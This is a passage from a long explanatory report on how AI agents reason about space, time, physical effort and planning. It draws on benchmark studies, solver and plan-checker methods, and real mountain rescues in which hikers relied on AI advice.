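The other 13 models, including GPT-5, had no tools, so the study can't show whether newer models write better programs. Newer models do show some signs of progress without code. GPT-5-mini found the largest rectangle in 60% to 85% of the generated rooms, depending on the room type, compared with 7% to 32% for GPT-4.1. It was no better at finding paths, partly because it sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a simpler test on a two-dimensional grid, lists GPT-5.4 at 99%.

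Code had similarly mixed effects in STARK, a benchmark from Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models*. In one task, four sensors at known positions each measure their distance to an object, and the model has to locate it. Each sensor gives the equation of a circle:

(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² = rᵢ²

Subtracting one equation from the others removes the squared unknowns and leaves a linear system. Writing code cut the error by 98% to 99% for four models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o. It cut the error by only 12% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, because o3-mini was already accurate.

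Following a moving object was harder because some sensors dropped out along the way. When the sensors measured distance, three of the five models did worse with code than without it. In a related task, a program written by o4-mini placed an object at (−12,246, 32,902) on a 10-by-10 grid. Quan and colleagues attribute the error to the program's sensitivity to its starting guess. The program lacked a line of code to reject points outside the grid, which would have caught the error.

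Code made no difference when models judged whether a driver could arrive by a deadline, because their measured error was already zero. The scoring discards the largest errors, so the models may still have answered a few questions wrong. All five models did worse with code on questions about whether a landmark has a place such as a police station nearby. Python can calculate distances but doesn't supply the locations of police stations.

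Developers can avoid some of these failures by giving the model finished tools, such as LimoBench's routing engine, instead of asking it to write its own. *RieMind* (2026) reports a similar benefit indoors, where ready-made geometry tools helped most with distances and sizes. The system received perfect data about each room, so its scores are an upper bound.

A finished tool can still contain a poor formula. For example, the US Army's equation for carrying loads would fail on steep descents even if a program calculated it accurately.

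### Deciding when to look something up

AgentTime showed that a clock solves the problem of measuring elapsed time, but using that information to decide what to do next is harder.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested this with a dataset called TicToc. In a typical case, an agent looks up the wait at a restaurant, and the user asks about it again later. After three seconds the agent can reuse its answer, but after three hours it should check again. The dataset has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, each with three time gaps. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

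Their score is a balanced accuracy, like the one for the car wash pairs. It averages the share of stale cases where the model calls the tool and the share of still-valid cases where it doesn't, so chance is 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, but they did so for both stale and still-valid information.

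Stating the elapsed time improved results by at most 1 to 4 percentage points, and most models didn't improve at all, so the difficulty wasn't subtracting one timestamp from another. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

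A general reminder to consider the time had little effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but not most of the others. Training on human preferences greatly improved small open models, including in settings outside the training data. All 18 models are now old. The reference answers also record what people preferred, not whether the information had changed, so a model could disagree with the annotators without making the result any worse.

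Agents can also call tools too readily. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that they often call tools for questions they could answer directly. The model's internal activity contained a clear signal of whether it needed the tool, but the model didn't reliably act on it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes that an agent should call a tool only if it can't do the task well enough alone and the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. For the parcel errand, that rule nearly always favours checking the route, because a call is quick and a wrong driving time can waste the whole trip.

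### Translating a request for a solver

Before a solver can schedule anything, it needs the constraints in a formal language. Suppose the user has to charge the car for 40 minutes and print a label, which takes 10, before driving 36 minutes to the depot and waiting 12 at the counter. The label can print while the car charges. Translation works as follows:

1. The model lists the actions, their durations and which ones have to finish before others start.
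2. It writes each dependency as a constraint, such as: start of drive ≥ start of charging + 40.
3. A program checks the format and returns any errors for the model to fix.
4. The solver finds the schedule with the shortest total time, which here is 40 + 36 + 12 = 88 minutes.
5. The agent turns the schedule back into ordinary language.

To finish by six, the user has to start by 4:32. If the model leaves out the requirement that charging comes before driving, the solver schedules both at once and returns 10 + 36 + 12 = 58 minutes. The format is valid and the solver reports success, but a user who starts at five will reach the depot at 6:16.

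*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on 600 scheduling problems of this kind, with 5 to 100 actions each. It compared three methods using four lightweight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the first, the model wrote the schedule itself. In the second, it translated the problem for CP-SAT, a constraint solver that accepts dependencies in the form shown above. In the third, it translated the problem into PDDL2.1, a version of the standard language for automated planning that includes durations.

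| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the schedule | 39% | 5% |
| Model translates for CP-SAT | 94% | 83% |
| Model translates into PDDL2.1 | 5% | 0% |

A workable schedule counted as wrong unless it was the shortest possible. With CP-SAT, three of the four models stayed above 94% even at 100 actions, which suggests that GPT-5-mini, the fourth, did much worse.

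The PDDL translations preserved only about 10% of the dependencies, compared with 99% for CP-SAT, because PDDL spreads each dependency over several statements. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a domain file defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects, while a problem file lists the objects, starting facts and goals. For the errand, charging needs the effect "car charged", driving needs the same fact as a precondition, and the goal must include every required task. If the model omits any of these, the solver may still return a plan.

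The models had mostly interpreted the tasks correctly but made errors translating them into PDDL. When they instead wrote a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, and an ordinary program converted it into PDDL, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. Developers can therefore remove many translation errors by leaving the conversion to a program.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the requirements partway through a set of kitchen tasks, for example by adding a dish. CP-SAT's accuracy was 46.1% when the model rewrote the whole problem after each change. It rose to 84.5% when completed actions stayed fixed, actions in progress kept their start times, and the model updated only the constraints that had changed.

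None of this corrects a bad estimate, because the problem descriptions supplied all the durations. If a model guesses 20 minutes for the 36-minute drive, the solver will find the best schedule for a 20-minute drive.

Missing constraints are also common in other uses of solvers. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a 2026 survey, reports that on one set of complex problems, the solver could run 91.1% of the programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% described the right problem. Returning the solver's error messages to the model helps only with coding errors, which make up 21% to 31% of failures. *FrontierOR* (2026) found that wrong or missing constraints were still the largest category of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%, while programming mistakes were the largest for the newer Claude Fable 5.

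One way to look for missing constraints, described in the survey, is to change a number and check whether the answer changes. If charging takes 50 minutes instead of 40, the correct schedule grows from 88 to 98 minutes, while the faulty one stays at 58. But an unchanged answer doesn't always indicate an error. Doubling the printing time to 20 minutes leaves the correct schedule at 88 minutes, because the label still prints before the car finishes charging. According to the survey, this kind of test raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model.

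### Proposing, checking and repairing

A plan checker leaves the planning to the model and tests the result. For the robot that tries to open the fridge while holding the milk, a repair loop would run like this:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. The checker works through it and stops at the first action whose preconditions aren't true, which is opening the door.
3. It returns the action, the reason it failed and perhaps the actions that are possible at that point.
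4. The model revises the plan, and the loop repeats until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that feedback listing the permitted alternatives helped models repair their plans, while feedback giving only the location of the error wasn't enough. The alternatives worked about equally well in ordinary prose and in a structured record.

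Checkers address a common weakness of language models, which is ignoring an action's preconditions. This was the most frequent cause of failure when *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. Some prompting strategies and agent designs cost 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The paper recommends using a checker to block impossible actions before the agent takes them.

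The loop is less dependable when the checker itself makes mistakes. Gao and Wu describe a framework for travel planning, LLM-Modulo, in which the critics that check a plan can be programs, other language models or people. A language model might reject a good itinerary or accept a bad one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models such loops with four probabilities: that the checker rejects a valid plan (a), that it accepts an invalid one (b), that a repair fixes an invalid plan (r) and that a repair damages a valid one (d). If a share v of plans is valid at first, the share after one round is

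v − v × a × d + (1 − v) × (1 − b) × r

An unreliable checker can help a weak planner but harm a strong one. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of valid plans and accepts 30% of invalid ones, and that revising the rejected plans fixes 30% of the invalid ones but breaks 50% of the valid ones. If half the plans are valid at first, one round of checking and revision raises the share to 55.5%. If 90% are valid, the same round lowers it to 83.1%, because there are more valid plans to break and fewer invalid ones to fix.

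### Constraints nobody wrote down

A plan checker that applies its rules correctly can still approve a bad plan if a rule is missing. For example, it would approve walking to the car wash to get a car washed unless someone had specified that the car must be there.

The best evidence comes from *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks. Its simulator distinguishes two kinds of failure. An immediate failure blocks a step, as when the agent tries to slice a lemon without holding a knife. A latent failure lets every step go ahead but spoils the result. For example, an agent might slice raw chicken and then use the same unwashed board for salad, making the salad unsafe to eat.

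The researchers tried several planning methods with GPT-5.4. One was the ReAct loop, with the simulator reporting any broken precondition after each step. Another was a prompt that told the model to predict each action's effects, check for broken preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if necessary.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without failures |
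|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Feedback after each step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predicting effects and checking for hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Step-by-step feedback removed nearly all the immediate failures but led to more latent ones. According to Lu and colleagues, latent failures increased because the feedback included no information about contamination, and the extra actions the agent took to correct itself created more chances to spread it.

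The prompt worked better partly because it made the model check for dangers that the feedback didn't cover. Asking only for safety checks halved the latent failures to 0.55 per plan, while asking only for a record of the kitchen's state left them at 1.13. The model could evidently apply many of the relevant hygiene rules but hadn't done so unprompted. Even with the full prompt, 46% of the plans contained a failure.

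A program can catch contamination once somebody writes a rule for it, which is how the simulator counted these failures. Developers can write such rules for a kitchen with a known set of objects and actions, but it's much harder to write them for an agent that accepts any errand.

Missing facts are easier to handle than missing rules because a checker can detect them. The verifiers in *interwhen* (2026) return "Unknown" when they lack a required input. If a rule requires a parcel to fit in the car but nobody has supplied the parcel's dimensions, such a checker would neither approve nor reject the plan, and the agent could ask the user to find out the size before setting off.

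## What does text leave out, and does training on images, video and robot data supply it?

A plan checker that returns "Unknown" can prompt an agent to ask how big a parcel is. But the agent can't ask about everything people learn from carrying boxes, such as how much harder a box is to hold after three flights of stairs. That knowledge has to come from training, and researchers disagree about how much of it a model can learn from text.

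### Why text might not be enough

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Someone describing a house move may mention that the sofa was heavy, but probably not that they changed their grip on the landing and stopped twice for breath. Some of this is hard to put into words. *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction* points out that a system without sensors can't experience properties such as "heavy" or "hot". A robot that works with people still has to consider that not everyone can lift a heavy object.

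A model may not need to feel weight to estimate it, just as a person can learn from a book that a grand piano weighs several hundred kilograms. The important question is whether models that learn from text do worse on things people sense with their bodies, such as weight, than on other subjects.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as emotion, size and how easy a word is to picture. Six covered the senses. The other five covered movement, measured as how much people experience a concept through actions of a particular body part, such as the hands or legs.

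The table shows the number of scales on which each model matched people. A model matched people on a scale if the researchers found no evidence that it agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| Model | Learned from | General (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
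| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on movement, which is the closest of the three groups to physical effort. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than other things, or that movement concepts depend more on having a body. However, the scales measure how strongly people connect a word with part of the body, not how tiring the activity is, so a model could rate "shovel" correctly for the arms and still misjudge how long someone can dig.

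GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 seems to show that training on images helps. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues report that the correlation with people's ratings on the visual scale was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. On the scale for feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Across all 18 scales, how closely a scale is related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

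This is only an association, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to separate their effects. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it didn't match people on any of the sense or movement scales. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer language-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model may not need images to reach GPT-4's level of agreement. The four main models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

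### What text records anyway

Text also contains a lot of indirect evidence about the physical world. A forum post may mention that it took two people to move a washing machine, and a delivery firm may list an extra charge for stairs. Neither gives a weight, but a model trained on thousands of such remarks could learn roughly which objects one person can carry. *Language writ large* stresses that language models have no sensory contact with the world, but suggests that regularities in human language may still explain some of their apparent understanding.

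Xu and colleagues' results on size support this view. GPT-3.5 learned only from text, but its ratings of the size of what words refer to matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched each other. Writers often compare sizes, which may be why size was easier to learn from text than bodily movement.

A model may also have learned more about bodily experience than its answers suggest. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 words on 11 scales for the senses and movement. They used a separate evaluation set to test whether the model's ratings grouped words in the same way as people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after this training.

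Training GPT-4o-mini on ratings of a few thousand words can't directly show it how people experience other words, so it had probably learned much of the relevant information already, and the extra training helped it express that information on the human rating scale. Training on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its ratings of movement in English, although the Dutch data contained no movement ratings.

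These results also suggest that image input doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before the extra training its ratings on the visual scale had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar difference between what models can state and what they bring up unprompted in tests of 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on given dimensions such as touch and emotion, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, not far below the estimated maximum of 0.87. When they were asked to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns, the best correlation was 0.38, against a maximum of 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

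Abstract nouns have little to do with physical tasks such as carrying boxes, but the cooking plans in *SIMMER* failed in a similar way. GPT-5.4 followed many more hygiene rules when the prompt told it to check for hazards, so in such cases a better prompt may help more than new training data.

### Learning a map from sentences

Distances are a cleaner test of what a model can work out from text, because they have exact answers. If one sentence places the library 3 km east of the park and another places the school 4 km north of the park, the library and the school are 5 km apart (√(3² + 4²)), even if the text doesn't include that distance.

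Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, tested whether a language model can work out distances between places from text. They invented a town of 1,024 places on a grid 100 km wide and trained a small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places. On the 20% of pairs they held back from training, the model's distances were off by an average of 0.11%. When it was trained on only 40% of the pairs, the average error was 2.63%.

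Xia and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to estimate each place's coordinates from the language model's internal activity. For places this network hadn't seen, its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the language model was trained on the town. The language model had therefore built something like a map rather than simply memorising the pairs, even though no sentence contained coordinates.

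This shows that a model can learn a layout from text if the text specifies it well enough. The model trained on exact distances and directions for roughly 419,000 of the town's 524,000 or so pairs of places, although two coordinates for each place would have been enough to fix the whole layout. Real writers are more likely to say that a café is "ten minutes from the station". That may be one reason the models in *LimoBench* placed real locations so poorly without tools.

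The model learned roads less thoroughly than positions. After further training on written directions, it gave the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of places when both had appeared in other training routes. It never gave the shortest route between places that had appeared in no training routes, although it had learned where they were.

The model also recovered badly from detours, which require the knowledge of road connections that it lacked. Xia and colleagues took routes that the model had got right and switched it to a different road partway through. Its next choice was a valid road only 12% of the time, and it ended up an average of 27 km from the destination.

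### How perception enters a planner

Robot developers have usually added perception to language models rather than waiting for text to supply everything. SayCan, a system from Google (2022), kept the two kinds of knowledge separate. A language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the request. Another model, which had learned from robot experience, used camera images to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed in the current scene. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

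score = usefulness for the request × chance of success here

Suppose a user asks for a sponge that is on a counter across the room. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't reach the sponge yet, so it goes to the counter. Once it arrives, its chance of picking up the sponge rises, and it selects that skill.

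The rule scores only the next action. A one-armed robot could still pick up the milk before opening the fridge, because picking up the milk is useful and likely to succeed at that moment. The rule also ignores time, so it gives a skill that takes five minutes the same score as an equally useful and reliable one that takes five seconds.

Later systems combined the two kinds of knowledge in one model. Liang and colleagues describe how PaLM-E converts images and other inputs into the same kind of numerical form as words, so a language model can use them together. RT-2 also represents movements as tokens, which lets the model control a robot directly.

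Several robot reasoning models available in 2026, including Gemini Robotics ER 2, take images or video as input but answer in text, while another system controls the movements. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, report that an earlier version, ER 1.6, supports spatial reasoning, task planning and success detection. Success detection, or judging whether an action has worked, gives an agent a chance to correct a bad estimate before its next step.

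Developers also use world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. A world model serves the same purpose as the rule M in the household benchmarks, but it learns from data instead of applying written preconditions. A video world model generates its predictions as new frames. Liang and colleagues explain that agents can use these models to test actions before carrying them out. But errors can accumulate because each prediction builds on the previous one.

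### A million examples from video

Lu and colleagues tested how much a vision-language model improves when it trains on video of people doing physical tasks. They used 22,201 clips, totalling over 770 hours, mostly filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol divided the clips into steps and recorded what had to be true before each action and what changed afterwards. It then turned these records into Causal-Plan-1M, a set of one million training examples made up of questions, answers and written reasoning.

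The researchers trained an existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on this set and called the result Causal Planner. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions based on other videos. The questions cover four abilities:

- judging whether an action can start
- predicting its effects
- putting steps in order
- recovering from failures.

The table also gives average scores on three tests by other researchers.

| Model | Lu and colleagues' benchmark | Average of three other tests |
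|---|---|---|
| Causal Planner | 45.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before the training | 33.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.2 | 58.9 |
| RynnBrain 1.1, a robot reasoning model | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 52.8 |

The training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the benchmark by 12 points, enough to overtake GPT-6 Astra, but every model was still far below the experts' score of 87. On the other three tests, Qwen3-VL-8B gained an average of only 4.3 points and still trailed GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to performance elsewhere, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped write both the training examples and the benchmark questions.

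GPT-5.6 Sol also graded half of the benchmark's tasks and scored answers during the last stage of Causal Planner's training, so Causal Planner could have learned to give answers that this particular grader scores highly. That doesn't seem to explain much of the gain, because Causal Planner still beat Qwen3-VL-8B by at least 11 points on those tasks when two other models graded the same answers.

Before the last stage of training, increasing the number of examples from 100,000 to a million raised the score from 37.0 to 42.3. Part of the overall improvement came from written reasoning about the videos, which GPT-5.6 Sol had produced. When the researchers left this text out of the earlier training stages, the final score fell from 45.3 to 40.9, a loss of over a third of the improvement.

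Lu and colleagues also tested the same models on the same questions without the videos and pictures. Causal Planner's score fell to 22.9, Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 19.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.1. On the four-option multiple-choice questions, models without video did no better than chance.

This comparison changes only the input, but it is weak evidence of what the models know because the questions, such as what had to be within reach before someone picked up a tool, are about particular clips. Without the clip, even an expert would have to guess. A fairer test of physical knowledge would replace each clip with a full written description.

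### Errors that images bring

A photograph can supply facts that a user wouldn't think to type, but the model has to read it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

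The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, because 58% of them include an image. Even so, models got the questions with images wrong about twice as often as the others. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results don't show how often models misread everyday photographs. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors even though it was one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon independently attributed 72% of them to perception.

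Current models usually answer these questions correctly, but not every time. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four attempts each.

| Model | Mathematics and following rules | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |

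This standard is strict, because one wrong answer out of 16 counts as a failure, but it is reasonable for an agent that looks at many images during a job.

Extra reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If a model has misread a picture, longer reasoning may not help because it starts from the wrong facts.

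A small error in reading an image can change a plan. Suppose a photograph shows five boxes, one partly hidden, and the user can carry two at a time to the car, with each trip taking six minutes. A model that counts four boxes will plan two trips and 12 minutes, but the user will need three trips and 18 minutes. Hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined.

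Facts can also be harder for a model to use when they are given as images instead of text. In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2 produced fewer feasible plans from page images than from text containing the same facts.

Models can do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. When *FlowBench* (2026) asked which objects lie within a certain distance of each other, people answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 80.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are approximate. Judging distances helps in deciding whether something will fit or is within reach. Results also vary between visual skills. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright on 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour.

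A model that reads an image correctly may still have to infer what the image doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Of these, 53% were errors in perception and 41% were errors in inferring something hidden or unstated. A photograph doesn't show how much a box weighs, and the photographs of puddles in the traversability study might not have shown how deep the water was.

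### Do the gains carry over to typed questions?

A model's visual training helps users who send only text only if it improves the model's answers to text. One way to test this, described in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, is to give text-only and grounded systems the same language-only task and compare their results.

A fair test for effort and time would use two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on video of people walking, lifting and carrying, and the other on a comparable amount of text. They would then ask both typed questions about duration, energy use and feasibility, and compare the answers with measurements. A difference in the typical factor by which the two copies' estimates were off would show what the video had added.

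Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran this experiment. Xu and colleagues compared models that differed in more than their training on images. Lu and colleagues started from a single model, but they added written reasoning along with the video and tested the result mainly on questions about video. They also didn't test it on a robot, so their scores don't show whether Causal Planner's plans would work in practice.

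Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which training on images brought models closer to human judgements of concrete words but made little difference for abstract ones. Boxes and stairs are concrete, so training on images might also help models answer typed questions about them.

When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers about sensory experience, its ratings improved far less than when they trained it on ratings, and on 5 of the 11 scales they were no better than before. If learning transfers poorly between two kinds of written question about the same subject, it may also transfer poorly from questions about video clips to estimates in minutes or METs.

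Causal-Plan-1M could support a direct test of duration estimates, because its annotations record when each step starts and ends. The benchmark tests what has to be true before an action and what the action changes, but not how long the action takes or how tiring it is. Causal Planner's higher score is therefore not evidence that it can estimate how long a user will take to carry five boxes to the car.

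## When do these errors matter for agents that act in the world?

If an agent estimates that carrying five boxes to the car will take 12 minutes and it takes 18, the error makes no difference to a user who has the whole afternoon. But it could cost the user a fine if the car is in a loading bay with a 15-minute limit.

### What makes an error costly

An error matters more when the agent calls no tool to check it, when there is little spare time, when feedback comes late, and when the action can't be undone. A rough formula shows how these conditions combine:

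expected cost = P(the error leads to a wrong action) × P(nothing catches it in time) × cost of the wrong action

When there is little spare time, even a small error can ruin the plan. The error is more likely to go uncaught if the agent skips the tool call that would check its estimate, or if feedback arrives late. The harm is usually greatest when the action can't be undone.

Suppose an agent guesses driving times from memory, and its guesses would make the user miss closing time on 30% of errands. If each wasted trip costs $20, the average loss is $6 per errand. A routing engine that catches 95% of the bad guesses cuts the loss to 30 cents (0.30 × 0.05 × $20). No similar tool can check whether the user can carry a parcel, so the agent has to ask, or the user will find out only when they try to collect it.

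The formula also covers errands that an agent wrongly rejects, for which feedback may never come.

### How much spare time to allow

The right amount of spare time depends on the accuracy of the estimate and on how bad it is to be late. Let c_early be the cost of each minute spent waiting after arriving early, and c_late the cost of each minute of lateness. The cheapest plan allows enough time to be punctual with this probability:

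P(on time) = c_late / (c_late + c_early)

An extra minute in the plan adds a penalty of c_early if the user would have been on time anyway, and avoids a penalty of c_late if not. Adding minutes helps until P × c_early equals (1 − P) × c_late, which rearranges to the rule above. Economists call this the newsvendor rule because a newspaper seller faces the same choice when deciding how many copies to stock. If a minute of lateness is nine times as bad as a minute of waiting, the user should plan to be on time nine times in ten.

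Turning that probability into minutes requires an assumption about the errors. Suppose they are log-normal and centred, so that the logarithm of the true time divided by the estimate follows a bell curve around zero. The spread of the curve, σ, then depends only on the typical factor f:

σ = √(π/2) × ln f

time to allow = estimate × exp(z × σ)

Here z comes from the standard bell curve and is 1.28 if the time allowed should be enough nine times in ten. With a typical factor of 1.2, σ is 0.23, and a task estimated at 60 minutes needs an allowance of about 80 minutes. With a typical factor of 2.6, σ is 1.20, and the same task needs about 280 minutes.

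| Cost of a minute late, relative to a minute early | Chance of being on time | Time to allow, typical factor 1.2 | Time to allow, typical factor 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 3 times | 75% | 70 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 9 times | 90% | 80 minutes | 280 minutes |
| 99 times | 99% | 102 minutes | 16 hours |

Claude Fable 5.1's forecasts of its own run time were typically off by a factor of 2.6, so that factor is realistic for at least one kind of estimate. The forecasts were also too high by a factor of 1.3 on average, so Fable would need somewhat less spare time than the table shows. The factor of 1.2 is only an illustration.

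An agent that replaced the worse estimate with the better one would let the user allow 200 fewer minutes at the 90% level, so a tool call that takes a few seconds is well worth making. The figures at 99% are less reliable because they depend on the far end of the curve, and a drive that normally takes an hour will hardly ever take 16 hours.

The rule also assumes that each extra minute of lateness makes the outcome worse. At a depot that closes at six, arriving at 6:01 is as bad as arriving at 6:30, so it's simpler to choose an acceptable chance of arriving in time directly. If that requires more time than the user has, the agent should suggest going tomorrow.

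### Mountain rescues

In August 2026, three novice climbers used Google's Gemini to help plan an ascent of Mount Shasta, a 4,322-metre volcano in California. They left their 2,560-metre camp at 3 a.m. and reached the summit 16 hours later. On the way down, they lost the route in the dark, one of them injured a knee, and they spent the night in a canyon.

ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes a statement in which the sheriff's office said Gemini had advised the group to bring "far less food and water" than they needed. The statement also mentions a "planned 8 hour ascent" without saying who came up with the eight hours. Engadget's *PSA* attributes that figure to Gemini.

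Eight hours was not an absurd estimate for fit climbers, but it left little room for error. The U.S. Forest Service gives about 6.5 miles and 7,000 feet of ascent for most routes on the mountain, which comes to 5.7 hours by Naismith's rule. The sheriff's office advises climbers to turn back if they haven't reached the summit by noon, and an eight-hour climb starting at 3 a.m. would end at 11. With a typical factor of 2.6 and the same assumptions as before, the group would have had only a 54% chance of arriving by noon. A 90% chance would have required a typical factor of about 1.08.

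The climbers also had plenty of feedback. Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* reports that they were at about 3,350 metres at 1 p.m., a height they would have passed before 7 a.m. on an eight-hour schedule. At their pace up to then, the summit was another 12 hours away. They discussed turning back but continued. Two hours later, one group of climbers advised them to turn around and another encouraged them to go on. They kept going.

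Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, puts part of the blame on those decisions. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) quotes him as saying of the AI's advice, "It wasn't terrible information." A fixed turnaround time would have protected the group even from a bad estimate, because if they were slow they would have missed the summit instead of spending a night on the mountain. It wouldn't have fixed the shortage of food and water, which they couldn't correct after leaving camp.

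In the two other rescues, the main problem was the terrain. In April 2025, rescuers near Vancouver helped two hikers who had become unsteady on snow while descending Unnecessary Mountain. Landymore reports in *Wrong Trail* that they were wearing flat-soled sneakers and that the rescuers brought them boots. The rescue team warned against relying on ChatGPT and Google Maps in the mountains, but its statement in The Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025) doesn't specify what either had advised. The hikers chose the shoes and kept going when they reached the snow.

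The AI's advice is clearer in a case from the Tatra mountains in Poland in July 2026. Two Lithuanian hikers wanted a shorter way to a valley, and an AI system suggested crossing Świnicka Ławka, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026). The route was too hard for them, and a helicopter had to rescue them. A route that is shorter on the map can take much more effort to walk, as the slope calculations for hikers show.

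AI advice about loads has also gone wrong. ExplorersWeb's *When ChatGPT Plans Your Trek* describes two men in Kyrgyzstan with packs of 25 to 30 kilograms but only 5 kilograms of food between them for nine days, or about 280 grams each per day. Even at 5 kilocalories per gram, which is high for trekking food, that provides 1,400 kilocalories, less than the 1,680 that a 70-kilogram person uses sitting quietly all day (70 × 24). The story comes from a Swedish adventurer who met the men, and it's unclear exactly what they asked ChatGPT. When the article's author asked about a well-documented trail in Greenland, ChatGPT suggested 6 to 8 kilograms of food, close to the 7 kilograms the author had carried there.

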